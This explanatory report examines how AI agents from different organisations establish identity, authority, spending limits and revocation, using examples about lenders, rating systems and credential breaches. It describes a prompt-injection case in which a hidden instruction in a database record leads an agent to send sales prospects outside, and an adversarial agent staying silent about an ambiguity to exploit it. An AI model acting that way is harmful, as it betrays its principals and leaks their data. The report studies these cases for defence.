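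Behaviour is one kind of evidence an owner can collect itself. Rose and colleagues give the example of an employee who normally opens 20 to 30 personnel records a day and suddenly requests more than 100. A check that uses the history of earlier requests could raise an alert where a check of each request on its own could miss the change. A supplier can likewise notice when a buyer's agent begins to ask for unusual data. But it sees only the requests made to it, so an agent that asks for a little from each of ten suppliers may look normal to all of them.

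### Three lenders and one borrower

Suppose a small business that can safely owe $60,000 in total sends an agent to borrow money. Three lenders each let such a borrower owe them up to $40,000. The agent asks all three at once for $40,000 each and truthfully states that the business has no other debts. Each lender's decision point verifies the agent's identity and authority, and finds that the request is within the lender's limit. All three approve, and the business now owes $120,000, twice its safe total.

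No lender admitted an impostor or broke its own rule. Each protected its own resource, its money, but still lent $40,000 to a business that may default. The caps did not protect even the lenders that set them, because the risk of each loan depends on the other two loans.

In defence of SP 800-207, this can fairly be described as a failure of credit policy rather than access control, because zero trust aims to stop unauthorised access and all three lenders authorised their loans. But protecting every resource separately still does not make the joint outcome safe. A lender could also check the borrower's other debts, though it would depend on the other lenders for that information. Because the agent applied to all three at once, even an up-to-date figure would have been zero.

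*Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026), a preprint from the company Tote AI, states that a decision-maker can always choose a valid action from what it observes if and only if all the situations that look the same to it share at least one valid action. To each lender, a borrower with no other applications looks the same as one with two more about to be approved. If a lender is supposed to grant $40,000 in the first case and refuse it in the second, it cannot work out what to do by reasoning, because the fact it needs is in another company. If it only has to keep the borrower's total borrowing safe, it can choose an amount that is safe in both cases, provided the other lenders do the same.

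### When a joint rule splits into local rules

Some joint rules need no coordination. If the lenders agree never to charge more than 15 per cent interest, each can check its own loans, and the joint rule holds if every local check passes. To test whether a rule splits this way, take any two outcomes it allows and replace one party's action in the first with that party's action in the second. If the result is always another allowed outcome, the rule splits exactly into local rules.

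The limit on total debt fails this test. It allows either the first or the second lender to lend $40,000 if the others lend nothing, but if both make their loans, the total is $80,000.

Local rules can still guarantee a safe total if they are stricter than the joint rule. If the three caps are *c*₁, *c*₂ and *c*₃, and the borrower may use each in full, the total is always safe only when

*c*₁ + *c*₂ + *c*₃ ≤ $60,000.

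Quotas of $20,000 each satisfy this condition, but they block a business that wants one loan of $40,000 and nothing else, even though that loan would be harmless. Quotas of $40,000, $10,000 and $10,000 would allow the loan from only one lender, and the lenders would have to agree on which one. Quotas also require a fixed list of lenders, which nobody can guarantee in an open environment. A fourth lender with its own $20,000 quota would raise the possible total to $80,000.

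The lenders could instead use a shared ledger. Each would reserve an amount before approving a loan, and the ledger would reject any reservation that took the total above $60,000.

| Rule | The agent asks one lender for $40,000 | The agent asks all three for $40,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| Cap of $40,000 at each lender | The loan goes ahead | All three loans go ahead and the debt reaches $120,000 |
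| Quota of $20,000 at each lender | The lender refuses a harmless loan | All three refuse, though each could lend $20,000 |
| Shared ledger with a limit of $60,000 | The loan goes ahead | One loan goes ahead and $20,000 remains available |

The ledger has to refuse reservations that would exceed the limit, because publishing a running total is not enough. Heng tested this with a team of three agents that had a joint limit of 20 command runs. The ordinary team exceeded the limit in all five trials, and a team that could see the live count exceeded it in four out of five. When the software around the agents kept the count and refused the 21st command, the team never exceeded the limit, and average progress on the task did not fall. Five trials of one task are weak evidence, and the agents were teammates rather than competitors. But lenders have another reason to want a ledger that refuses reservations,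 because two of them could read a total of zero at the same moment and both lend.

*The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) found the same pattern in a larger simulation, of purchasing by a fleet of agents. Every purchase stayed within a limit per purchase and a limit on frequency, so checks on individual purchases approved them all. The fleet still exceeded its total risk tolerance in all 300 runs, reaching 2.4 times the tolerance on average. A common budget prevented this in every run but left about half the tolerance unused, because it counted each purchase at a cautious estimate, about twice its average exposure. A central budget can therefore refuse harmless actions too. Three competing lenders would also first have to create a place to keep a common budget, which the fleet already had.

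They are unlikely to achieve this through individual restraint. Reid and colleagues argue that when agents draw on a common resource, an organisation that restrains its own agents soon loses out to those that don't, so a shared framework has to enforce the limits. If one lender cuts its cap to $20,000 on its own, it loses business to the others, and the borrower can still reach $100,000.

*Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026) considers a joint rule that limits the difference in approval rates between groups of applicants, rather than a total. Each component of a lending system can treat applicants with equal scores equally and pass its local check. But if one group's scores are generally lower, the groups' overall approval rates may still differ by more than the limit.

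Comparing approval rates at each lender would not fully solve this either. Suppose one lender approves 80 per cent of applicants from each of two groups and another approves 20 per cent from each, so neither favours a group. If 90 per cent of the first group apply to the generous lender, 90 per cent of the second group apply to the strict one, and the rest apply to the other lender, the overall approval rates are 74 and 26 per cent. Local rules could prevent this by making both lenders approve nearly the same share of applicants, but few lenders would accept that.

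### Data that loses its conditions

Two companies are enough to cause a problem when they share data. Suppose a borrower lets a lender read its bank statements only for this loan application. The lender records that condition in its policy database. Its agent then sends the statements to an outside firm that verifies income, as the condition permits, but does not include the condition. Months later, the firm's agent uses the statements to choose businesses for an insurance offer. The firm's decision point approves this use because nothing in its records forbids it.

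Reid and colleagues call this a data obligation failure, in which data reaches another organisation without the permissions and duties attached to it, such as consent or contractual confidentiality. The lender cannot take the data back or control what the other firm's agent does with it. Rose and colleagues acknowledge more generally that a decision and enforcement point "cannot apply additional policies beyond its location in the flow of traffic".

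Unlike the limit on total debt, the borrower's condition can be split into local rules, because each company can check whether its own use of the statements serves this application. But the outside firm does not know the condition exists. The lender could send the condition with the file and require the firm by contract to honour it. They would also have to agree on what it means, for example whether "this application" includes a routine review six months after the loan.

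The lender can also reduce what it sends. Reid and colleagues recommend keeping a separate working context for each counterparty and filtering outgoing messages for data the agent is not allowed to share. They also describe a design in which the agent handles only placeholders, such as a label for a date of birth. Separate software inserts the real values, and only in fields the recipient is authorised to receive. This is a strong protection against accidental leaks, because an agent cannot reveal a bank balance it has never held. It does not help with the income-checking firm, which needs the real figures.

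### Gateways between domains

To apply its policy to dealings with other companies, a company needs a place to enforce it. *A Trust and Authentication Framework for Cross-Domain Agent-to-Agent Communications* (King, Ramdhany and Liu, 2026) proposes a gateway for each trust domain. All traffic between agents in different domains passes through the gateway, which is an enforcement point that consults a decision point.

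The proposal has little formal standing. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. King and colleagues submitted it as individuals on 15 March 2026, and it expired on 16 September. The IETF's record listed no working group for it. By contrast, the IETF's working group on workload identity adopted *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, a draft by Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), and by September had replaced it with a draft of its own. Adoption commits the group to working on a text but does not make it a standard.

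Under the proposal, the procurement agent gets a token limited to the task from the buyer's company. The buyer's token service then requests an exchange, and the supplier's domain issues a short-lived token. This new token restricts which resource the agent may use, for what purpose, and how far it may delegate the work. The two agents authenticate each other, and the supplier's side checks the token, the chain of delegation and its own policy before acting. Both companies record the exchange under the same workflow.

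This gives each company a better place to apply its own policy, but the companies still have no common policy. King and colleagues require each domain to enforce its own policy on incoming requests. They do not standardise policy languages and ask for consistent enforcement only within a domain. Runtime safety and content filtering are also outside the proposal's scope, so a hijacked agent with a valid token could pass the gateway. In the lending example, three correctly configured gateways would have exchanged the borrower's tokens and let all three loans through.

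*From Conversations to Commitments* (2026) adds a local ledger to a similar design. Each organisation's gateway checks what its agents may do, with whom and up to what exposure. It records each approved decision in the organisation's own ledger before publishing it to the counterparty. Agents cannot bypass the gateway to sign a commercial record or commit resources, even through administrative or recovery paths. This could stop one lender's agents from committing the same money twice, even if the counterparty is dishonest. However, the lender's ledger does not record loans from the other two lenders.

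It also matters who runs the gateway. The simplest arrangement is one gateway on each side, but King and colleagues also allow a single gateway to translate between two protocols and authenticate both parties, and they do not settle who should operate it. If the buyer operates it, the supplier has to trust the buyer's translation of the supplier's offer. If an outside company operates it, both sides rely on that company's staff. Rose and colleagues warn that an administrator with access to the policy engine's configuration can make unapproved changes. A single company can address this insider threat by logging and auditing its administrator's changes, but with a shared gateway, at least one party relies on an administrator it does not employ.

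The proposal limits what such an operator may do. The authorities on both sides must know of and consent to any inspection of traffic, and a gateway that re-signs a message must preserve evidence of the original signature. These safeguards make secret interference harder, but they do not determine whose policy applies when the two companies' rules conflict.

An outside operator could, however, see all three loan applications and keep a ledger to enforce the $60,000 limit. The lenders would have to accept the operator's refusals, report loans made by other routes and let the operator see their business. If one lender stayed out and kept its own $40,000 cap, the other two could still lend $60,000 between them, and the borrower could owe $100,000.

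## Who vouches for another organisation's agent

A ledger that limits a borrower's debt to $60,000 works only if lenders can tell when two applications come from the same borrower. A business that could apply under three names could borrow up to $180,000. Companies have no common issuer of identities to prevent this, so the recipient of a message has to rely on someone else to vouch for the sender's identity.

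### Four questions about a sales agent

When the procurement agent receives an offer from a sales agent, the buyer may want to know whether this is the same agent that quoted a price last week, which organisation runs it, which principal it acts for, and whether that principal will answer for a broken promise. These are separate questions, which is easy to forget because a phone call from a familiar account manager settles them all at once.

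A cryptographic key is enough to recognise a returning agent. The sales agent signs each message with a private key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check the signature. If the same key signed both offers, they came from the same party, unless somebody has stolen the key. The supplier may still have replaced the agent's model and instructions between the two offers. Keys also have to be replaced regularly, and King and colleagues recommend that an agent's identifier stay the same when this happens. Somebody then has to confirm that the new key belongs to the same agent.

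A certificate or a web domain can show which organisation runs an agent, but it may not show whom the agent is acting for. A hotel that correctly identifies a travel service still doesn't know which of the service's clients a booking agent represents. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, recommends access tokens that name both the user who delegated a task and the agent that carries it out. These tokens would replace the common practice of letting agents log in as their users.

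Whether the principal can be held to account depends more on law and money than on cryptography. A buyer might know exactly which company it is dealing with, but also that the company has no assets and that suing it abroad would cost more than the order.

A valid credential can therefore settle one of these questions and leave the rest open. South gives an example from MCP, which let any client register itself with a server and receive credentials automatically. The server can recognise the client when it returns, but can't link it to a developer, an organisation or anyone else accountable for it. An A2A agent card can name a reputable company and list impressive skills, but the agent's own operator writes it. Hu and Rong (2025), in *Inter-Agent Trust Models*, class the card as a claim rather than a credential, which a third party signs. If the operator signs the card, readers can check that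 nobody altered it in transit, but the description could still be false.

### Five sources of trust

Two companies can exchange keys when they sign a contract. They can also join a federation, in which each member's identity provider (the system that issues logins to its staff and software) vouches for that member's agents. A company can also rely on the other organisation's control of an internet domain, for example when a supplier publishes an agent card on its own website. A commercial platform or payment network can vouch for the agents it admits. Finally, an agent's owner can create a decentralised identifier (DID), a name that the owner controls with a key. Owners usually combine a DID with verifiable credentials, which are statements about the holder signed by an outside issuer.

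| Source of trust | Who issues the identity | Who can revoke it | Who is left out | What happens if the issuer fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral agreement | Each company, for its own agents | The issuing company; the other can also stop accepting it | Any company without a contract | The damage mostly stays between the two companies |
| Federation | Each member's identity provider | That provider; the federation can also expel the member | Non-members, and firms too small to run or hire an identity provider | Every member may accept the false identities |
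| Internet domain | The domain's owner, with a certificate authority confirming control | The owner, the certificate authority or the domain registrar | Agents without a domain, such as one on a private laptop | Whoever takes over the domain can pose as its agents |
| Platform or payment network | The operator | The operator | Anyone the operator has not approved | Every business that relies on the operator loses the check at once |
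| DID with credentials | The agent's owner creates the identifier, and outside issuers sign the credentials | Issuers can withdraw credentials, but usually only the owner can retire the identifier | Agents for which no recognised issuer will vouch | The identifier survives, but the credentials lose their value |

A bilateral agreement is the best of these for making someone answerable, because a contract names a legal entity and often a court. Hu and Rong find that A2A suits this kind of setting, where companies know the participants in advance and can keep lists of permitted agents. But fifty buyers and fifty suppliers would need 2,500 agreements before every buyer could deal with every supplier, and none of those agreements would help with a supplier that the procurement agent has only just found.

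With a federation, the same hundred companies each join once. South describes federations that do this without a shared identity provider, using the OpenID Federation standard or ordinary certificates. Each member still has to decide whom it trusts to vouch for an agent. King and colleagues require every trust domain to define which authorities it recognises, what level of assurance it demands, and how it issues and withdraws credentials.

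Federation members also depend on each other's security. Inside a company, an identity provider can examine the machine an agent runs on before issuing an identity, as in the SPIFFE standard for software identities. South points out that this requires knowing and controlling the infrastructure. The other members cannot repeat the examination, so they have to trust the issuer's result. An attacker who steals the issuer's signing key, as in the email theft that NIST cites, can create false identities that pass the same checks as real ones.

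Domains are cheaper and more open. Under Web Bot Auth, an agent platform signs its web requests so that a site can verify where they came from. South described it in October 2025 as an IETF proposal backed by companies including Cloudflare and Vercel. The signature identifies the platform but not its user, so a retailer could learn which AI browser company a request came from without learning which customer sent it. Domains are also weak evidence that anyone is accountable, since almost anybody can rent one. They help most when the buyer already knows the supplier's real domain.

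A payment network can do more to hold participants accountable, because it may know the account holder and can exclude a participant that cheats. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), from Google, PayPal and others, uses signed records of what a user authorised. According to Hu and Rong, its early reliance on lists of approved participants makes it harder for newcomers to join and may concentrate power in the platforms. An honest supplier that the operator turns away may have no other way to reach the same customers.

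DIDs avoid this dependence for the identifier itself. An agent can keep its DID when it moves to another platform. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026) describes the Agent Network Protocol as using DIDs to identify agents and routing messages without a central registry. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) combines DIDs with verifiable credentials and a naming service. The case for such designs is that an open network has no owner to trust. *Trust Without Trusting* (2026) argues on these grounds that SAGA, a system in which a central provider enforces policy, is strong within one administrative domain but across a whole network assumes the trusted party that its critics want to avoid.

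However, a DID alone shows only that the same party is still in control. The other answers have to come from credentials, and Hu and Rong observe that these require at least one trustworthy issuer, a secure link to the agent's key and timely revocation. If a sales agent presents a certificate from an auditor the buyer has never heard of, the buyer has to find out who vouches for the auditor. Having a choice of issuers is better than having only one, but the buyer still needs to trust somebody.

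No common standard brings these sources together yet. Reid and colleagues list agent identity standards among the missing infrastructure that their controls depend on. South warned that the proprietary systems identity vendors were building for agents had little ability to work together. A buyer will probably have to combine sources, for example by checking a supplier's domain, asking for a credential that names the legal entity, and paying through a network that handles disputes.

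### An inventory that anyone can join

The six agencies want a company to check its registry of agents regularly against the agents that are running. Ethereum's *ERC-8004* proposes registries that no single company runs, so that agents can find and choose each other across organisations "without pre-existing trust". It uses blockchains, which are shared ledgers that many computers maintain without a single administrator. One registry gives each agent a number and a link to a description, another holds ratings from clients, and a third is for independent checks of an agent's work.

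In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected the records on three blockchains from the launch in late January to 13 May 2026 and counted 173,473 registered agents. About 7 per cent had a valid description and at least one declared service. The share was 3 per cent on Ethereum, 4 per cent on BNB Smart Chain and 15 per cent on Base. On Ethereum, 53 per cent of agents had never had a link to any description. The registry for independent checks had no confirmed deployment on the main networks.

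Reserving a name before building the agent is legitimate, so these empty entries are not evidence of fraud. But they do show that a listing in an open inventory is weak evidence that an agent exists. A company can find dead entries in its own registry by checking its servers, but nobody can check the servers behind every agent on a public blockchain. An ERC-8004 identity is also a token that its owner can transfer, while the ratings stay attached to the agent's number. A buyer that relies on last month's ratings may therefore be dealing with a new owner.

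### Twenty satisfied customers

In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many. Ratings are an easy target. Suppose ten real customers each rate a sales agent 70 out of 100, and a buyer deals only with sellers that average at least 90. The seller can invent customers and have each of them give a rating of 100. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, the number of false ratings it needs to reach a target *t* is

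*k* = *n*(*t* − *m*) / (100 − *t*),

rounded up to a whole number. Here that is 10 × 20 / 10, or twenty invented customers.

Xiong and colleagues, who give this formula, also measured the price of a rating in ERC-8004. The median was 5.5 cents on Ethereum and about a quarter of a cent on Base, so the twenty ratings would cost $1.10 or about five cents. Many real agents have so few ratings that the attack is easier still, and the median agent needed only one more perfect rating to pass 90. ERC-8004 also does not limit ratings to 100, so in the example a single rating of 290 would raise the average as much as all twenty. Attackers can use the same weakness to lower a competitor's average. The agent with the most ratings had 1,552, with an average of 99.9, and one rating of about minus 155,000 would have brought that average to zero.

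A better formula solves only part of this problem. Xiong and colleagues recommend using the median or a trimmed average, which stops one absurd value from deciding the result. But in the example, eleven invented customers, fewer than the attack on the average needed, would outnumber the ten real ones and raise the median to 100. No formula for combining ratings can prevent this kind of attack if creating new identities takes almost no effort or money.

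ERC-8004 forbids owners to rate their own agents, but an owner can still do so from another account. To estimate how many reviewers were separate people or organisations, Xiong and colleagues traced the money that first funded each reviewer's account. Between 59 and 91 per cent of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, shared an original funder with other reviewers. This is indirect evidence, since strangers might receive their first funds from the same exchange. But the largest groups also gave the same scores and labels to many agents, which looks more like automation than independent opinion. Without the suspect ratings, 87 per cent of the rated agents on Base, 78 per cent on BNB Smart Chain and 16 per cent on Ethereum would have no ratings left.

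The ERC-8004 specification warns against averaging everyone's ratings and leaves users to choose which reviewers to count. A buyer can do this only if it knows which reviewers are real and separate, so it still needs someone to vouch for them. Another remedy is to accept ratings only from paying customers, but at least 98.7 per cent of the ratings on each blockchain came with no evidence of a payment or a task. Requiring proof of payment would deter attacks by making them more expensive, though a seller could still pay itself through invented customers and lose only the fees. On a marketplace that takes 5 per cent of each sale, a false rating for a $1,000 order would cost $50 rather than a quarter of a cent.

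Even honest ratings from real customers can mislead, because an agent can improve its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks, as *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) points out. The paper separates reputation, which is a public history, from trust, which is a private threshold that depends on the task. Hu and Rong describe a more deliberate strategy, in which a seller behaves well on small deals and then cheats on a large one. Two hundred punctual deliveries of printer paper are therefore poor evidence that a seller will honour a $2 million server order.

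### Moltbook's 17,000 owners

Moltbook had a rating system too, called karma. Wiz, the security company whose investigation produced the figures mentioned earlier, reports in *Hacking Moltbook* that the site had 1.5 million registered agents and about 17,000 human owners, or roughly 88 agents per owner. The figures came from a database that Moltbook had accidentally left open. Anyone could register agents in a loop with no rate limit, and people could post as agents because the site couldn't check whether an account was run by an AI.

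With an average of 88 agents per human account, the number of agents that support a post is a very poor guide to how many people do. The average does not show how many agents each person had, and owning 88 isn't an attack. The 17,000 are also accounts rather than people, and one person could have opened several.

The open database also contained the agents' access tokens. *Lessons from Moltbook*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes such a token as effectively an agent's proof of identity. An outsider who copied one could post and send messages as the agent, and the site would accept them as genuine. After a single configuration mistake by the platform, nobody could be sure that any agent was the same one as before. Moltbook secured the database within hours of hearing from Wiz.

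Meta agreed to acquire Moltbook on 10 March, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026). Tech Newsday's *Meta acquires AI agent network Moltbook* quotes an internal message in which Vishal Shah, a Meta executive, praised Moltbook as a registry where agents are "verified and tethered to human owners". Moltbook may have improved its checks by then. But the database that Wiz examined in January already linked agents to owners, and the link did not show whether the owner was a distinct person or was the one using the agent's token.

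### Tying every agent to a verified principal

A stronger proposal is to require every agent to be linked to a person or company whose identity somebody has checked. Parts of this have support. King and colleagues recommend identifiers that can point to an accountable operator or owner, and Xiong and colleagues want rating systems to limit the influence of each principal rather than each account.

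The requirement would considerably improve accountability. The seller with twenty invented customers would need twenty real people or companies to lend their names, and a buyer whose supplier's agent broke a promise would know whom to pursue. But the requirement would not have prevented the three loans, because every lender already knew who the borrower was. It also wouldn't fully stop Sybil attacks, since one person can set up several companies. Registering a company costs far more than opening a blockchain account, so the expense would deter someone who wants better ratings for a small shop, but perhaps not someone planning a large fraud.

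How much privacy is lost depends on how the link works. A person can compare prices in ten shops without giving a name. If the person's agent had to present the same verified identity in each, the shops could combine their records and learn what the person looked at, could afford and decided not to buy. South warns that the traceability needed for audits also makes this kind of tracking possible. Cryptographic methods can let an agent prove one fact, such as its authority to see medical data, without revealing who it is, but South considers integrating them with existing identity standards and regulation a significant unsolved problem.

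As a simpler compromise, the issuer could give each person a different pseudonym for every marketplace. Each person would keep the same pseudonym within a marketplace, so it could count their ratings once, but two marketplaces could not match their records by pseudonym. The issuer would know the real name and could disclose it in a serious dispute. This protects shoppers from the marketplaces but not from the issuer, whose list of names and pseudonyms would be valuable to thieves and governments.

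A universal requirement would also exclude people who have no documents that an issuer accepts. It could exclude a small foreign supplier that appears only in a company register the issuer doesn't check. A journalist might also have good reasons to send an agent to a company's website without revealing who sent it. South raises the possibility of a two-tier web, in which identified agents get access and anonymous ones face restrictions.

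Self-hosted agents are a harder case because they have no platform to vouch for them. Someone who runs an OpenClaw agent on a laptop could get a credential from a bank or a government and use it to sign a statement that the agent's key acts for them. The statement would identify the owner but would give no reliable information about the software, which the owner can change at will. A rule that recognised only agents from approved platforms would exclude this owner even though they can be identified.

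The rule would also be difficult to enforce. South notes that a user's actions are nearly impossible to distinguish from those of an agent operating the user's browser. Agents that declare themselves would have to be verified, but a dishonest owner could avoid this by letting an agent pass as a person. The customer's account and order number are probably more useful to the retailer's refund desk than a test for agents, because they show whose purchase is in dispute whether a person or a program is typing.

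Hu and Rong suggest a more proportionate arrangement that tolerates pseudonyms when little is at stake and requires a link to a legal entity, or a pseudonym that still allows recourse, when the possible harm is high. This seems right for the procurement agent, which can ask for a price anonymously but should have a supplier's legal name before it orders servers. But any threshold for individual transactions encourages people to split a large fraud into small ones. If a retailer offers each new customer's agent a $20 credit without verification, an attacker with 1,000 pseudonyms can collect $20,000. The retailer should also cap the total it gives to unverified agents. Unlike the three lenders, it can enforce this limit alone, because all the credits come out of its own account.

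## Authority, revocation and binding commitments between organisations

The retailer can enforce its cap on credits by itself, but when two companies deal with each other, control is divided. Whoever runs a system grants permission to use it. The principal grants an agent authority to act on its behalf. Whether the agent can bind the principal, so that the other side can hold the principal to a deal, depends on the law and on what the principal has led the other side to believe.

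A trainee in a purchasing department might have a login to a supplier's website and instructions to collect quotes. The login is permission to use the site, and the instructions are authority to ask for prices. Neither lets the trainee buy anything. But if the company has paid for every order the trainee placed over the past year, the supplier can reasonably treat the next one as binding, even if a manager withdrew the trainee's authority that morning without telling the supplier. Lawyers call this apparent authority. A program isn't a legal person, so it isn't an agent in the legal sense, but a company can just as easily lead suppliers to believe that its software has authority it lacks.

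### A lorry for the servers

The procurement agent is authorised to spend up to $20,000 on servers, including delivery. It finds a supplier that doesn't deliver, so it asks a freight company's agent to arrange a lorry. It sets aside $1,500 until 5 p.m. on Friday, for one shipment only, and rules out subcontractors. The freight company's systems weren't designed for the buyer's categories, so somebody has to translate each limit.

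| Limit the buyer sets | What the freight company needs to know | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| At most $1,500 | Which currency, and whether the sum includes tax and waiting time | The buyer's payment system, when the invoice arrives |
| This shipment only | Which of its own job numbers matches the buyer's order | The freight company |
| Until 5 p.m. on Friday | Which time zone, and whether the deadline is for booking or delivery | The freight company, when it accepts the job |
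| No subcontractors | Whether a self-employed driver counts as one | The freight company |

The buyer can refuse to pay an invoice for $1,900, but it will learn about a subcontractor only if another firm's lorry arrives, and it may not find out even then.

Kolhe (2026), in *AI Security*, writes that delegation rules such as "read-only" or a maximum of two handovers rarely survive the move to another trust domain. By the third handover, a token may still pass validation but contain no evidence of who delegated the task or within what limits. Kolhe, who works on agent security at the identity company Okta, wants tokens to include cryptographically protected constraints. That would stop anyone from removing the ban on subcontractors in transit, but it would not give the freight company's dispatch software a place to store the ban or a person there a reason to look it up.

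An agent can also hold several valid grants and combine them in a way that nobody approved. Kolhe gives the example of an agent with separate tokens for two customer databases run by different providers. An attacker hides an instruction in a record in the first database, telling the agent to forward sales prospects from the second to an outside address. The agent reads the instruction with one token and carries it out with the other, so each provider sees only a permitted action. Salesforce fixed a related flaw, known as ForcedLeak, in its Agentforce product, where hostile text in customer records could have led agents to send data outside. It now lets these agents send output only to web addresses on a trusted list, whatever they have read and whichever credential they used.

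Spending limits need a similar check. An agent authorised to spend $20,000 could authorise two brokers to spend $15,000 each. Each grant would be within the agent's limit, but together they would exceed it. The buyer can prevent this by deducting every grant from a single balance.

### From $20,000 to $10,000

Reid and colleagues describe a case in which an agent's spending limit changes while it is negotiating. A company sends a procurement agent to an online marketplace with authority to spend $20,000 on server hardware. Server maintenance prolongs the negotiation over several days. During that time, the person responsible realises that they meant to authorise $10,000 and corrects the figure in the company's access-management system. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. The company's practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process.

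There was no attack, and the agent's credentials were genuine. Reid and colleagues attribute the error to how the company implemented its access system, and they suggest that the agent should seek confirmation before it commits. It would be safer still to have a separate program hold the key that signs orders and check each order against the current limit before signing. An agent still working from the old figure could then agree to pay $16,000, but it could not produce a signed order for that amount.

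The buyer can build the signing program alone, but it needs the marketplace to treat only signed orders as binding. If a chat message reading "agreed at $16,000" also counts, the agent can commit the company without using the program. The controls that Reid and colleagues assign to the marketplace include a structured acknowledgement of terms and a clearance period. Both agents issue the acknowledgement before a transaction, and people can review it and software can compare it. The clearance period follows the transaction and gives either principal time to object before the deal takes effect.

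The cost of a clearance period falls mostly on the seller, which must hold stock for an order that may be cancelled. A buyer could order the same servers from three suppliers and cancel two of the orders at the last minute. A marketplace could charge for cancellations, or offer the period only on large orders, where a mistake is expensive enough to justify the wait.

A supplier might instead ask the buyer's company directly whether the agent still has authority, but the answer can reveal the agent's spending limit. If a credential states a limit of $20,000, the supplier also learns how high it can push the price. Even a service that answers only yes or no reveals the limit if the supplier can keep asking about different amounts. A supplier that starts with a range of zero to $20,000 and halves it with each question can find the limit to within $100 in eight questions. The buyer's company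 can avoid this by confirming only a price that both agents have already agreed on, and only once per deal.

### The price of a slow withdrawal

How much damage stale authority can do depends on how fast the agent trades. If an agent closes *r* deals an hour worth *v* each, and other companies go on accepting its authority for *t* hours after the principal withdraws it, the unwanted commitments can reach

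*E* = *r* × *v* × *t*.

Suppose an agent closes 24 deals an hour at $10,000 each. If its authority remains valid for another 60 minutes, the exposure is $240,000, compared with $20,000 (two deals) if it remains valid for another 5 minutes. Each deal can be within the limit for a single purchase.

These figures are the worst cases for one-hour and five-minute credentials that nobody can cancel early. If a principal withdraws authority at a random moment, half the credential's life remains on average, so the average figures are $120,000 and $10,000. However, an agent with a five-minute credential must renew it twelve times an hour instead of once, and a short failure at the issuer can stop a negotiation partway through.

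The formula also counts only the time after withdrawal, but somebody has to notice the problem first. If that takes two hours, the agent can commit $720,000 with a credential that survives another hour, and $500,000 with one that survives five minutes. Cutting the delay by 55 minutes still saves $220,000, but most of the loss happens before anyone tries to revoke the credential. A limit on total spending works better here. If the signing program stops at a total of $50,000 until a person approves more, the loss stops there too, however long people take to notice. The drawback is that legitimate orders also have to wait for that approval.

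Revoking an agent's credential also leaves its earlier messages in effect. Suppose a buyer's agent offers a supplier $9,500 at 10:00, the buyer revokes the agent's authority at 10:15, and the supplier accepts at 10:30. The agent did nothing after losing its authority, but the supplier has accepted an offer that was valid when the agent made it. Under the United Nations convention that governs many international sales of goods, a buyer can generally revoke an offer only if the revocation reaches the supplier before the supplier sends its acceptance. An offer that sets a deadline for acceptance may be irrevocable until then. A buyer that revokes an agent's credential therefore also needs a list of the agent's open offers and a way to tell each recipient that they are revoked. Very short deadlines, such as five minutes, would reduce the problem, but a supplier that needs human approval may not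 be able to answer in time.

### 700 organisations that trusted one chat agent

The best-documented failure of revocation across companies involved stolen credentials. Companies use Drift, an AI chat agent sold by Salesloft, to identify promising sales leads on their websites, and many had given it OAuth tokens for their customer records at Salesforce. Google's Threat Intelligence Group, quoted by Kolhe, found that an attacker used compromised tokens to target these Salesforce accounts from 8 August 2025 until at least 18 August. More than 700 organisations were affected. Drift revoked its credentials on 20 August, but Cloudflare, one of the customers, received no notice until 23 August.

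Kolhe concludes that the incident exposed the lack of a standard protocol for telling every connected company at once that a credential is no longer valid. The dates only partly support this. A revocation signal can go out only after someone discovers the theft, and by 20 August the attacker had been copying data for at least ten days. A perfect signal that day would have prevented any further theft, but to prevent the earlier copying, someone had to notice that an approved application was exporting far more data than usual, and each customer could see only its own share of the exports.

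Faster notice would also have let Cloudflare replace exposed credentials sooner. The stolen support cases contained 104 of its API tokens, the credentials that programs use to call its services. Revoking Drift's access did not disable these tokens. Cloudflare had to find and replace them itself, and for three days it did not know that it needed to. After a breach, a company that has shared data with another organisation's agent may therefore have to revoke secrets that it never meant to share and that the agent's operator has no record of.

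The case is evidence about the risk of many companies giving one outside service standing access. It involved no negotiation between agents. The attacker used the tokens directly and did not need to mislead a language model, so the same thing could have happened to a calendar plug-in. A procurement agent with long-lived logins to fifty suppliers' systems would give a thief similar reach. Short-lived tokens would help, unless the thief also obtained the credential that renews them.

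### Eighteen of what

The coffee order described earlier failed even though both agents had authority, because one read the record as 18 bags for 7 March and the other as 18 crates for 3 July.

Reid and colleagues recommend an agreed vocabulary for terms such as "delivery" and "place order", in addition to a common message format. Dates and quantities are easy to standardise, because two companies can agree to write the year first and put the unit in its own field. Words about authority are harder, because "authorised" might mean that a manager has approved the supplier, or that the supplier may now ship. Similarly, a limit of $10,000 might or might not include tax. If the buyer's agent reads it as excluding a 10 per cent tax and accepts a price of $9,800, the invoice will be for $10,780, which is over the limit if the buyer meant it to include tax.

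The acknowledgement before a deal catches these errors only if it adds information. If both agents repeat the record, both will confirm a quantity of 18 and a delivery date of 03-07-2026. If each has to state the weekday and the total weight, one will write Saturday and the other Friday, and the weights will also differ. Software can compare these values without any knowledge of the coffee trade.

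An agent may also notice the ambiguity and keep quiet. According to Reid and colleagues, OWASP's list of threats to agents includes differing meanings as something an adversarial agent could exploit. If a supplier has too many crates, its agent has little reason to ask whether the buyer meant bags. For such cases, Reid and colleagues suggest that the agreement state in advance whose reading is authoritative, since otherwise each principal can sincerely claim that its own agent was right.

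### Signed shopping instructions

Payment companies are trying to record a shopper's delegation in a form that a stranger can check. In the version of AP2 that Google published in September 2025, these records are called mandates. A cart mandate is used when the shopper is present. The merchant signs the contents and price of the basket, and the shopper signs to approve exactly that basket. An intent mandate is used when the shopper is away, and they sign their conditions beforehand, for example two concert tickets for under $200 in total. A separate payment mandate shows the card issuer and the payment network that an agent took part and whether the shopper was present.

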